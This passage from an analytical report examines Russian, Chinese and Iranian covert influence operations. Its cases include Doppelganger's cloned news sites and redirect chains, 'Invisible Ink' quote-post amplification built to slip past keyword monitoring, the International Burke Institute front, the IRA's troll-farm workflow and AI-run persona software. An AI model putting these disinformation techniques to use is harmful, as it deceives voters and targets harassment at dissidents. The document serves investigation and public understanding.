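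The *Harbour Courier* in the port example would be harder to expose, because no real newspaper exists to disown it. Investigators would have to rely on its six-week-old registration, its missing reporters and the forged bank statement. Such sites are common. Euronews (2025) reported that Reporters Without Borders had counted 85 sham outlets still active in France that November.

### Doppelganger's returns

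Doppelganger continued after press coverage in August 2022. Qurium lists at least a dozen new domains from the middle of September, several of them for newspapers the operators had already copied. Most of the likes were fake, so success with readers doesn't explain why the operators continued. Alaphilippe and colleagues thought that the operators partly wanted people to notice them, to show that Europe couldn't stop Russian disinformation. A simpler explanation is that domain names are cheap and nobody had made it expensive to continue.

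According to *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026), the operation had reached Israel by July 2023. The security company Cybereason found copies of the Israeli news site Walla. One fake page claimed that Israel's ambassador to Ukraine had called Ukrainian national heroes "executioners of the Jewish people".

Sanctions and seizures did not end the Doppelganger operation either. CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) traced each step between a link and the fake article it led to, and found that the operators relied partly on European and German companies, even though the EU and the US had sanctioned some of the people involved. In September 2024, the US Department of Justice identified 32 of the operation's domains. IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, noted that the buyers had paid in cryptocurrency from wallets associated with Russia. Some of the sites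 did not imitate existing outlets. DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024) describes one invented for Americans interested in LGBTQ+ issues, with topics such as trans youth and "woke wars".

By late 2024, the operation had changed on Facebook and Instagram. It ran adverts showing an image with a few words on it and no link, which Meta calls "memes to nowhere". These adverts gave outside investigators no website to examine, so most of what is known about this phase comes from Meta.

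In late January 2026 the adverts stopped for more than a month. They resumed in March with a new target, Hungary, shortly before its election. They suggested that the opposition party Tisza would make shadowy deals with Brussels at Hungarians' expense. Meta says it removed the accounts before the vote. In late May the operation returned to targeting France and Germany, but not Israel. Meta gives no reason for the pause. The operators may have been reorganising, because several new campaigns with different methods appeared afterwards, but they could equally have had a technical or budget problem. Meta did not attribute the other Russian network in Hungary, the one that renamed its Pages, to Doppelganger.

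Meta attributes the new campaigns to the same organisations. It linked one campaign, aimed at the EU and Ukraine, to the Social Design Agency. This campaign used invented brands such as "Pulse NWS Media" and sent readers to fake news sites through redirects that again filtered visitors by location. Its Pages had about 1,300 followers. ANO Dialog ran two more campaigns, one of which supported the "Strong Armenia" party and the billionaire Samvel Karapetyan.

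The second ANO Dialog campaign covered Moldova, Ukraine, the United States and several African countries, and it used polls as propaganda. The operators ran surveys with emotional, leading questions and advertised the results as trustworthy statistics. In 2022, the poll results on the fake Bild site were written into the site's code in advance. This time real people may have answered, which would make the figures harder to dismiss, although a survey built on leading questions measures very little.

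### The October 2026 wave on X

On 16 October 2026 a new wave came to light, just before elections in the United States and Israel. According to Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), more than 50 "seed" accounts on X had each posted once, in three bursts between 7 and 9 October. They posed as Israelis writing in English and as French voters. The main message to Americans and Israelis was that the two US parties no longer agreed on supporting Israel and that Democrats had turned against it. The French posts blamed President Macron's spending on defence and Ukraine for cuts at home.

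More than 1,000 amplifier accounts, most of them created in bulk on 5 October, then spread the posts. They quoted a seed post without adding any words and placed the quotation under unrelated popular posts, including celebrity news. Alethea calls this "Invisible Ink" because keyword-monitoring tools find no text to match.

Many of the seed posts linked to copies of three news sites, Israel's Walla and France's *Le Parisien* and *Le Point*. Each link passed through one of 16 disposable domains, then a page that screened visitors, then a redirect server. The articles carried forged bylines from Walla and the news agency AFP. Many of the posts on X used the same picture as the top of the article, so the operators had probably prepared the two together. The two French domains were registered seven seconds apart on 12 May 2025 and the Israeli one 90 minutes later. The operators then held them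 in reserve for 17 months.

Alethea measured how fast the amplifiers quoted 15 French seed posts. Five hours after those posts appeared, the accounts were still producing about 80 quote-posts a minute, an average of one every 11 seconds for each seed post. This fits the size of the network, because 1,000 accounts that each post once every 14 minutes would produce about 71 a minute.

However, Alethea also states that the network could give "a single seed post" a new quotation about every five seconds, without showing how it calculated this. If the whole network had concentrated on one post, a new quotation would have appeared every three-quarters of a second. An interval of five seconds would mean that the accounts were dividing their effort among six or seven posts. That may have happened in another wave, but the correct figure for the French posts is 11 seconds.

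The estimated total of 150,000 quote-posts is possible, since at 80 a minute the network would have needed about 31 hours, and the waves were spread over three days. But X was suspending the accounts during that time. By 10 October only about 38,000 quote-posts were still visible, so nobody can now count the rest from public pages.

Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, acknowledged that none of the posts had many views or interactions, but thought there were so many posts that the messages had probably reached an audience. Her remarks come from a *New York Times* article summarised in InternetUA's *Росія активізує операції з впливу на американських виборців напередодні проміжних виборів* (2026). Volume is weak support for her view, because an account can place a quotation under a thousand popular posts without anyone scrolling down far enough to see it.

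### The International Burke Institute

An operation that copies a newspaper exploits its existing reputation, but the newspaper can object. The people behind the International Burke Institute (IBI) instead created their own institution, which was far more elaborate than an earlier front, United World International. DFRLab's *Disinformation campaign removed by Facebook linked to Russia’s Internet Research Agency* (2020) describes United World International as a website that posed as an independent think tank and whose managers included several people connected to the IRA.

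The International Burke Institute's main product was the Burke Sovereignty Index, which supposedly measured the real independence of nearly 200 countries in seven areas, including "cognitive sovereignty". Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, reports that the United States came first, China second, Switzerland third and Russia fourth. This ranking looks more credible than one with Russia at the top, and the operators could still use America's first place against it. One of the institute's articles described President Trump arriving in Beijing with the world's highest score and then giving up some of his country's autonomy.

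Most of the other material was real research, but the website misrepresented who had written and published it. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

Some of the false credits may have been careless. The site attributed an article on migration to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, but Kate Hooper, a migration analyst, had co-written it. OpenAI thought the false credits were meant to obscure where the material came from, though this one looks just as much like a mix-up of two similar names. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) found that the website corrected the credit after the exposure.

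The list of experts was easier to check, because reporters could contact the people on it. Radim Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, told Šlerka's newsroom that he had nothing to do with the institute. Brandt reported in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that at least three current or former experts from her think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations, were on the list and had never heard of IBI. UNICEF denied that it was a partner. Two of the listed scholars, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute existed.

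The institute's website domain was registered in February 2025, but Quiroz-Gutierrez found no published material from before October in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. However, OpenAI's sample includes articles dated September. The archive may have missed a few weeks, or the operators may have backdated some articles to make the institute seem older.

The operators also tried to get other people to cite the institute. According to Meta, they placed papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites. Websites that imitated magazines such as *Forbes* and *Rolling Stone* carried content promoting IBI. Šlerka found that reputable media and academic texts eventually cited the index and some of the studies. Readers who see the index in a respectable article have no particular reason to look up the institute behind it.

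The institute rejected the accusations, arguing that a citation of its work doesn't prove that the third party cooperates with it or shares its aims. This is a correct defence of the people who cited the index, but it doesn't explain the copied articles or the experts who knew nothing about their role. Brandt observed that the statement had no named author and did not address UNICEF's denial, and that the institute lists no founder or leader.

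### Real articles with hidden promoters

Operators can also spread journalism without altering it, concealing only their own role. ANO Dialog's American campaign aimed to improve the image of Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of Russia's president. The operators placed favourable coverage in "pay-to-play" outlets, which publish articles for money, and bought adverts to promote one such piece on a site called *Wall Street Publication*. They also promoted real articles about Dmitriev from Reuters and Politico, and circulated surveys asking Americans whether they viewed him positively. Meta found the same approach in the Armenian campaign, which repeatedly boosted real news that suited its aims.

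As with the IRA's city news feeds, the selection of articles could be deceptive even when the articles were true. Readers who saw a story from Reuters or Politico could not know that a Russian organisation had chosen it for them. The pay-to-play article is a less clear case because its content was also promotional and the outlet's name made it look like financial journalism.

Some fronts do original reporting. *The new face of foreign influence* (Davis, 2026) describes Redfish, which presented itself as a grassroots left-wing collective until reporters exposed its Kremlin backing in 2018. Its staff, former employees of Russian state media, made a well-reviewed documentary about the fire at Grenfell Tower in London, alongside material that openly served Russian foreign policy. Even an accurate documentary could help the operation, because viewers who trusted it were more likely to trust Redfish's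 later material.

Davis also mentions African Stream, a supposedly independent pan-African outlet. In September 2024 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said Russia secretly ran it through the broadcaster RT. The EU's diplomatic service used the looser term "state-linked", which could mean anything from funding to full control.

### How investigators decide who is responsible

Investigators attributing an influence operation need different evidence for each thing they have to show: that a set of websites and accounts belongs together, that it continues a known operation, that a particular company runs it, and that a particular government or client ordered it.

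In the October case, the two French sites' domains were registered seven seconds apart, which is good evidence that one buyer acquired both but does not identify the buyer. Alethea links the sites to Doppelganger because the silent quote-posts, the four-stage redirects and the choice of outlets all match earlier waves. To identify the company behind the operation and its client, Alethea relies on the US Department of Justice and on American and European sanctions. These sources identify two Russian firms, the Social Design Agency and Structura, as having worked at the direction of Russia's presidential administration. Other investigators use the same official attribution, so there may be far fewer independent findings than reports that name the Social Design Agency.

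Alethea holds its conclusion with "high confidence". In US intelligence writing, a confidence level describes how good the evidence is, and a word such as "likely" describes how probable the conclusion is. "Very likely" means roughly 80 to 95%. Private companies don't have to follow this convention, and OpenAI gave no percentage when it said the accounts that promoted IBI were "very likely" Russian in origin. According to Euronews, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future says that many of the sham French local outlets are "likely" the work of John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who has lived in Moscow since 2016. "Likely" still allows a serious chance that somebody else is responsible, but headlines often drop the word.

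Similar techniques can mislead investigators, because several operations share them. IES (2026), a Polish research institute, describes how VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, divides the Matryoshka operation into "seeders", who post false material on X, and "quoters", who quote it in replies. Alethea found a similar pattern in the operation it investigated, but Matryoshka's quoters reply directly to newsrooms and fact-checkers. The two operations also impersonate some of the same outlets. Meduza's *How Russia is impersonating French news outlets* (2026) lists *Le Parisien* among the victims of Matryoshka's fake videos, and notes that "Matryoshka" is only researchers' name for the activity. The operators may not divide their work the way researchers do.

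For this reason, some investigators describe a group of recurring tools, servers and habits before they try to identify who controls it. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger hub* uses the term "Information Manipulation Sets" for such groups.

Shared suppliers can also mislead investigators. Doppelganger and ANO Dialog used the same contractor, so an investigator who recognised its work could easily have merged two campaigns with different managers. Alethea acknowledges that commercial vendors sell bulk accounts, screening redirects and copied sites. Most of the amplifier accounts in the network it investigated had location labels pointing to Turkey, but Alethea found nothing connecting them to Turkish actors and thought Turkish sponsorship highly unlikely because the network attacked Turkey. The labels probably reflect where the operators, or whoever sold them the accounts, connected to the internet.

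An imitator could also copy an operation so that somebody else gets the blame. In September 2022 Alaphilippe and colleagues had found Russian-language file names, a Russian domain seller and pro-Russian content, but they declined to name an operator and said they could not entirely exclude a false flag. Meta, which had its own account data, attributed the operation to the Social Design Agency later that year. Doppelganger has since become easier to copy because researchers have published so much about its methods. An imitator would still have had to pay for three convincing news sites, leave them unused for 17 months and then run more than 1,000 accounts, all to spread messages that suit Moscow, so a Russian operator is the simpler explanation.

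JISS, an Israeli security think tank, reported that Doppelganger's managers told the operators in June 2024 "not to touch Israel and Turkey", but the October 2026 posts impersonated Israelis and attacked Turkey. This counts slightly against the match, though orders can change in two years, particularly before an election. The American officials whom the *New York Times* consulted were unaware of this campaign, although they had noticed that Doppelganger and the Social Design Agency were becoming more active.

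When a fake article appears under a publisher's name, the publisher knows for certain only that it didn't produce the article. After false articles appeared under the name of *The Forward*, an American Jewish news organisation, it denied producing them and said they appeared to belong to a campaign linked to Russia, but the subheading of its *Fake ‘Forward’ articles posted online and circulated on X* called the source and motivation "unclear".

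Some investigators also sell protection against the kinds of operations they expose. Alethea uses the web page announcing its October findings, *Operation Doppelgänger*, to offer readers briefings on their organisation's "risk posture" and demonstrations of its monitoring platform, Artemis. Recorded Future and Graphika also sell monitoring, and Cybereason sells computer security. EU DisinfoLab, Qurium and CORRECTIV are non-profits, but they too need funders who think the problem is serious.

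Alethea sells monitoring, so it benefits when an operation looks large and existing tools look inadequate. Its emphasis on 150,000 quote-posts that keyword searches miss serves that interest, but it also published facts that weaken the impression, including the low engagement and the possibility that commercial vendors supplied parts of the network. Readers can judge such work best when they can check the evidence, as Qurium allowed in 2022 by publishing the domain names, registration dates and server addresses on which it based its conclusions.

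## What court files, leaks and operators' own reports show about paid trolls

Qurium and Alethea could work out when someone bought a domain and how its visitors were redirected, but not who was writing or how much a manager expected them to write per shift. That information has to come from inside an operation. Prosecutors, leakers and former employees have supplied some of it, and so have AI companies, because operators now use chatbots for their paperwork.

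A genuine internal document can still be wrong, so it matters a great deal who it was written for. A manager has little reason to mislead staff about what to post, because the work depends on those instructions, but someone reporting results to a client or superior has a strong reason to exaggerate.

### The Internet Research Agency

The fullest official description of a troll company is *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), the US Department of Justice's indictment of the IRA, two companies accused of funding it and thirteen people. According to the indictment, the IRA registered as a Russian company in July 2013 and later worked from an office at 55 Savushkina Street in St Petersburg. It employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, data analysis, IT, finance and search-engine optimisation (getting pages to rank higher in search results).

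In April 2014 the company formed a department, sometimes called the "translator project", for American audiences. By July 2016 it had more than 80 employees. It had its own head, a deputy, analysts who studied American politics and a group that examined data.

The company called its paid trolls "specialists". They worked day and night shifts so that their posts would appear at plausible hours in American time zones, and managers circulated lists of US holidays to help them post suitable material. Each specialist might run several fake personas. Managers also advised them on how many accounts to operate, how to mix text, graphics and video, and which accounts should publish original posts while others promoted them. The Iranian network of creators and amplifiers that Meta removed years later divided its accounts similarly.

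Supervisors checked that posts looked American and followed the political line, and sent back corrections. In September 2016 a reviewer told the specialist running a Facebook group called "Secured Borders" that it had too few posts criticising Hillary Clinton. The company also tracked the size of its audiences and the likes, comments and reposts on individual posts.

As part of the preparation, two employees spent most of June 2014 travelling through the United States after telling American officials that the trip was personal. They bought cameras and disposable phones beforehand and discussed how they would leave in an emergency. A real activist in Texas advised other employees, who were posing online as Americans, to concentrate on "purple states", where either party might win. They then used the phrase in their own planning.

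The specialists also recruited Americans who didn't know whom they were helping. For rallies in Florida, they paid one person to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Clinton in a prison uniform. These people appeared as themselves, so they weren't paid trolls, but the company had hidden who was paying them.

#### What the money paid for

The IRA's money came mainly from Concord, a group of companies controlled by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. In September 2016 the IRA asked Concord for more than 73 million roubles (about $1.25 million) for the month, including roughly one million for bonuses. Concord recorded its payments as software support and sent them through about fourteen bank accounts in the names of affiliated companies.

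The budget of $1.25 million a month covered all of Project Lakhta, not just interference in the American election. The project also addressed people in Russia and several other countries. According to a later filing by the US Department of Justice, it included companies such as the Federal News Agency, and only some of its work concerned the United States.

That filing comes from the case against the project's bookkeeper, who, according to DFRLab's summary, managed payments for salaries, advertising, travel, office rent, furniture and supplies. Such records are hard to explain away, because a company that only pretended to employ hundreds of people would not need to buy furniture for them.

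#### What former employees described

Former employees had described much of the routine before the indictment. Adrian Chen's 2015 *New York Times* investigation included the account of Lyudmila Savchuk, an activist who took a job at the company to expose it. Savchuk worked twelve-hour shifts, two days on and two days off. In two shifts she had to produce five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. Managers used bonuses and fines to keep people working.

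Marat Burkhard, another former employee, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty in 2015 about a team of three who staged arguments on Russian local forums. One criticised the authorities, and the other two answered with a supporting link or picture. In the port example, by contrast, one employee plays the docker, the economist and the mother. Burkhard's quota was 135 comments in a twelve-hour shift, or about one every five minutes without a break.

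These accounts come from people who worked on Russian-language sites, so the quotas they describe may not have applied to the translator project. Savchuk also took the job with a declared aim. But Savchuk and Burkhard described similar shifts and staged conversations, and prosecutors, using a different kind of evidence, later described shifts and close supervision in the American department.

No jury tested the indictment. The individual defendants did not appear in an American court, and prosecutors dropped the charges against Concord in March 2020, shortly before a trial. An indictment contains allegations that prosecutors select, but some of the evidence in this case came from the accused. Irina Kaverzina, a specialist, wrote to a relative in September 2017 that the FBI had "busted our activity (not a joke)" and that she and her colleagues had been covering their tracks. Prigozhin said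 in 2023 that he had founded the company and run it for a long time.

The company's existence, location and funder are therefore about as certain as anything in this field. But its own records of likes and reposts cannot show whether its posts changed anyone's vote.

### A bot farm run by a security service

By 2024, prosecutors described an operation in which software did much of the work the IRA's specialists had done by hand. In July, the US Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) that investigators had searched 968 accounts on X and seized two domain names. According to the department, Russia's state broadcaster, RT, had developed the bot farm, and the Federal Security Service (FSB), the country's domestic security agency, operated it. The operators used AI to create fake personas, many of them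 supposedly American, and promoted messages that suited the Russian government. X suspended the accounts that were still active.

On the same day, American, Canadian and Dutch agencies published a technical advisory on software called Meliorator. In its control panel, false identities were called "souls" and the actions they would perform were called "thoughts". An operator could choose a group of souls and assign them the same thoughts, such as liking or reposting particular messages. A manager at the IRA who wanted more personas needed more specialists or had to give each of them more work, whereas a manager using Meliorator could add more souls in the software.

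This makes the number of accounts a poor guide to the number of people. The department's announcement doesn't establish how many operators there were, and a handful could have run all 968 accounts. It also makes "bot" and "paid troll" harder to distinguish, because someone on a salary still chose the messages.

Investigators presented this evidence in affidavits, which have a different legal status from the IRA indictment. These are sworn statements that ask a judge to approve a search or seizure. The judge has to find probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and normally hears only from the government. The FBI could inspect the accounts and domain records, so the technical link between the accounts is probably sound. Outsiders have less evidence for judging who inside RT or the FSB gave the orders.

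### The Social Design Agency's papers

Papers from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind much of Doppelganger, became public by several routes, including an affidavit the Justice Department filed in September 2024 when it acted against Doppelganger's domains. The affidavit included planning documents and drew on records of meetings with officials in Russia's presidential administration. One proposal, the "Good Old USA Project", listed its American target audiences, including swing-state voters and video game players. The company also kept a list of more than 2,800 influential people in 81 countries whose social media activity it monitored.

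Some of the documents contain the kind of instruction a paid troll would receive. Belton and Menn (2024), in the *Washington Post* article *Russian trolls target U.S. support for Ukraine, Kremlin documents show*, quoted an order for a comment of no more than 200 characters. The order left the wording to the employee, who was to pose as someone from the suburbs of a big city who opposed military aid to Ukraine and wanted the money spent on America's own border.

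A separate leak went to a group of European news organisations. VSquare's *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (2024) reported that the company had claimed 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. That is about 280,000 a day, which would take more than 2,000 people working every day at Burkhard's quota of 135 per shift. Either software posted most of the comments or somebody inflated the number, or both.

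Both sets of papers were released deliberately. A European intelligence service had obtained the documents that Belton and Menn used, and prosecutors selected the ones in the affidavit to support a seizure. Governments and leakers may hold back papers that make an operation look amateurish or that would reveal how the papers were obtained. This doesn't make the published documents false, but readers can't assume the most striking pages are typical of the rest.

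#### Did the company oversell itself?

Thomas Rid (2024), a political scientist who studies disinformation, argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* that the Social Design Agency misled the Russian officials who paid it. The company needed to keep its government contracts, and officials in Moscow had no easy way to check whether it had changed German voters' minds, so it reported what it could count. It also collected Western news reports, fact-checks and official warnings about its Doppelganger campaign and presented them as signs of success. If Rid is right, exposing the campaign helped the company promote its work to the government.

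Both the fake likes on the early articles and the adverts that Meta blocked fit this view. If the company had persuaded many readers, it would presumably have shown its client evidence of that instead of a folder of hostile press cuttings.

*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) uses the leaked files to assess the company's capabilities and treats the copied news sites as only one part of its work. If that is right, the failure of those sites is weak evidence about the company's other work. Attention may also have been part of what the client wanted, as Alaphilippe and colleagues suspected in 2022. If so, a worried headline in a German newspaper was a result the client had paid for, and the company did not deceive the client by reporting it.

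The Russian government's continued payments are the weakest part of the case for the company's importance, because a client that believes inflated reports will keep paying too. The payments would be stronger evidence if officials in Moscow had measured opinion independently before renewing the contract.

Rid makes a strong case that the company exaggerated its results. He doesn't establish that it had no effect, since it may have exaggerated a small one. But the 33.9 million figure is not a reliable measure of how far Russian propaganda spread.

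### What contractors offer to clients

In August 2025, Goldstein and Benson of Vanderbilt University described 399 pages of documents from GoLaxy in *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act*. GoLaxy is a Chinese technology company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents described a system that would collect social media data, build profiles of individuals and use AI to produce messages tailored to them through realistic fake personas. According to the researchers, the company had worked on material about Hong Kong and Taiwan and had assembled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress.

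GoLaxy told the *New York Times* that the newspaper's information about it was false. It denied building a bot network or a psychological profiling system, or doing any work connected with elections or Hong Kong. It said its products relied mainly on publicly available data.

The two accounts conflict directly on Hong Kong and elections, but the statement about GoLaxy's data does not rule out the profiles, because a company can build them entirely from public posts. A file about a member of Congress doesn't establish that anyone sent messages to that politician's supporters. The disclosure was much stronger evidence of the capabilities GoLaxy wanted than of a campaign against Americans, and the researchers did not identify such a campaign in the United States.

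The same caution applies to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to the network who translated a list of services for unnamed clients. The services included running accounts on X and Telegram, setting up a bilingual "investigative journalism" site about Africa, placing paid articles in French-language media and providing a network of amplifiers.

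The user also edited a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found posts on X and Telegram that matched comments the user had generated, but no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals, perhaps because nobody bought them. The proposals are evidence of what the seller thought clients wanted and how much the seller hoped to charge.

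### "Cyber special operations"

OpenAI had a better chance to compare claims with events in the case of the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose status reports covered "cyber special operations". The reports described a programme against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. Its more than a hundred named tactics ranged from flooding conversations with irrelevant posts to frightening dissidents' families.

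According to one draft, 300 operators in the user's province worked on Chinese and foreign platforms. There were references in other drafts to equivalent teams elsewhere in China. OpenAI concluded that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. This estimate is cautious, since a few more provinces with teams of the same size would bring the total above a thousand. But all the staffing figures come from one user's drafts, and nobody outside the programme has counted the operators.

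The user also claimed that teams in the province had experimented with running AI models on their own computers, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, but the material it found online did not appear to come from its own models. If the claim is true, OpenAI saw some of the office work, while much of the content was produced on systems it could not access.

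#### The campaign against Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help with a plan targeting Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan called for operators to post negative comments about her, accuse her of far-right sympathies, write to Japanese politicians from email accounts in the names of foreign residents, and stir up anger over living costs and American tariffs.

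About two weeks after the refusal, the user returned with a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. It had almost the same headings as before and listed hashtags the operators had launched, including one that translates as "right-wing symbiont".

OpenAI searched for that hashtag and found a small number of posts on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, starting in late October. Many of the accounts were created in the same weeks. In November, accounts posting the same memes switched to a more natural Japanese version of the phrase, apparently because somebody had noticed that the original sounded foreign.

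This is unusually good evidence. The plan existed before the posts appeared, so the user was not claiming credit for a campaign they had read about. The hashtag was also so rare that an outsider was unlikely to have come across it. But the evidence does not establish that the user directed the operation, since a clerk or an assistant could have had the same documents.

#### Matching the other claims

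The strength of the other matches varies, as the table shows.

| Claim in the user's drafts | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Operators built a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website with personal details of more than 20 dissidents | A site with exactly that name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024 |
| They spread a fake obituary and gravestone pictures of the dissident Jie Lijian | A Voice of America report about such posts in August 2023, and an X account that published an obituary that month |
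| They provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X, filed thousands of complaints about the replies and created lookalike accounts | X had restricted Hui's account, and several lookalikes appeared in search results, but nothing public could confirm the complaints |
| They created accounts on Bluesky in dissidents' names before the dissidents could join | Five apparent copies of Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 |
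| They posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident | Nothing public to compare with the claim |
| They forged papers from a US county court to get a platform to remove an account | Nothing public to compare with the claim |

The false death notices had been in the news two years earlier, so anyone could have known about them. The five Bluesky accounts are more persuasive evidence because they all date from the same day and few people had reason to notice. X might have restricted Hui's account for reasons unrelated to the operators, and OpenAI did not claim to have confirmed the complaints.

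A single X account attacked some of these targets. In January 2025 it posted nine replies attacking a prominent dissident known as Teacher Li and a human-rights group, Safeguard Defenders. It was then inactive until 19 November, when it posted the hashtag against Takaichi. An ordinary user who held all those opinions would be less likely to express them in two short bursts ten months apart, the second with a slogan almost nobody else used.

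The drafts also included poor results. In one, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. In another, the user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days of the Takaichi campaign. These figures are more believable than the claims of success, because an official trying to impress a superior had little reason to invent them.

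The user claimed that some of the dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI took this seriously, though it noted that Teacher Li, Hui and another named target were still active at the end of November 2025. A harassment campaign that reaches almost nobody else can still drive its target offline if that person reads all the posts.

### Reports to superiors in two 2026 cases

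Other operators have also exposed themselves by using ChatGPT for office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used the chatbot to polish work reports containing details of the operators' security precautions. The same accounts asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and used ChatGPT to sort usernames and links into worksheets. Investigators can see from these requests how the operators organise their accounts.

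In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more operations whose members used the chatbot for internal reporting. OpenAI called the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

#### Dark Clark

The Russian operators tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in several countries there. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to superiors whom OpenAI could not identify. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), only a minority of their work with the chatbot involved generating fake material. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had been trying to do less work and that this had helped get them caught.

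Some of the operation's staff apparently did not know they were working for it. The operators used the name "Mia Clark" to run the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America and the Indian diaspora there. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that "Clark" hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI believed the local employees had done the work in good faith.

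Such employees make paid trolls harder to count, because they received money from a covert operation but did not pretend to be anyone else. Unlike the people behind the International Burke Institute, Dark Clark's operators paid for real research. This cost more, but it meant the center had employees who could truthfully say it was a real employer.

In the most detailed claim in their reports, the operators wrote that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Peru in the name of Lima's regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. Some schools supposedly did so and sent back photographs. The operators claimed that they then placed stories about the events in the Peruvian and Polish press.

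Part of this is easy to confirm. A Peruvian outlet, *Extra*, reported that one such event had taken place, and NPR found that a Polish report about it had prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI also found the press coverage. It is harder for an outsider to confirm what caused the event, because the coverage does not establish who emailed the school, and the same operators had claimed credit for other people's work.

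Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". The operators had reported successes they had nothing to do with. OpenAI still put the operation in category five of six on its impact scale, largely because a politician had responded to the Peruvian story.

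Some of the operators' claimed successes point to a possible connection with Politology, also known as La Compania, a Russian network that grew out of Prigozhin's operations. The operators took credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Investigators had previously linked both to Politology. The operators had also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology.

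OpenAI could not tell whether the operators worked for Politology and were reporting their own work, or were outsiders who had read about Politology and claimed its achievements. The operators were known to claim others' achievements, which makes the overlap weaker evidence of a link. OpenAI did not attribute the operation to Politology.

More is known about Politology itself because its papers leaked. In February 2026 the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners reported that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had taken over the network. According to Lautman's summary, they identified more than 60 Russian operatives, who recruited journalists and paid local media in Africa and Latin America to publish stories. In July another group of investigators found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions connected to the network's coordinator in the Central African Republic. The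 invoices are good evidence that Politology paid for the tools, but nobody has connected those accounts to Dark Clark.

#### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT more directly to produce their material. They invented seven journalists, polished the journalists' long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and drafted emails offering the articles to editors. They also wrote batches of social media comments and, according to Antoniuk, internal reports.

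The main product in this case was published articles, which were easy to check. OpenAI found almost 100 under the seven names, in about a dozen outlets, dated between July 2025 and October 2026. According to NPR, NBC News found at least 21 of them, by four of the invented authors, in the Middle East Monitor, a British website. Operators can make up a number of persuaded readers in a report more easily than a published article, because a superior can open the article's link. The comments were also easy to count, but few people had liked or answered them.

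OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial company running a campaign for a client, but it could not identify the company. It also did not establish how many people were using the seven names. One employee could have posed as all seven journalists by using a chatbot to polish the English and draft the emails.

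## Interviews, undercover reporting and test purchases: the commercial market

OpenAI could not identify the company that seemed to be behind the seven invented journalists in its Iranian case. Such firms hide from investigators but still have to find customers, so researchers have been able to learn about them by interviewing people in the trade, posing as clients and buying fake engagement.

### From account sellers to clients

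Suppose lawyers for the company that wants the port lease hire a public relations firm to build local support. The firm pays a freelancer to post as the docker, the economist and the mother, and the freelancer buys likes from a website that sells them by the hundred. The website's owner gets the accounts behind those likes from a supplier who registers them in bulk. If a reporter exposes the docker as fake, the company, which never spoke to the freelancer, can truthfully say that it never ordered the fake persona. The account supplier may never have heard of the port.

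Investigators have found real operations using businesses of each kind. According to Meta, some of the fake profiles in the pro-Russian network in France and Spain appear to have come from account farms, which create accounts to sell. The French agency Viginum tracked one customer through reviews on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. The customer, "paullussac", had apparently ordered a logo for a fake Palestinian charity and AI videos for viewers in Togo or Gabon. The logo's designer may well have thought the charity was real.

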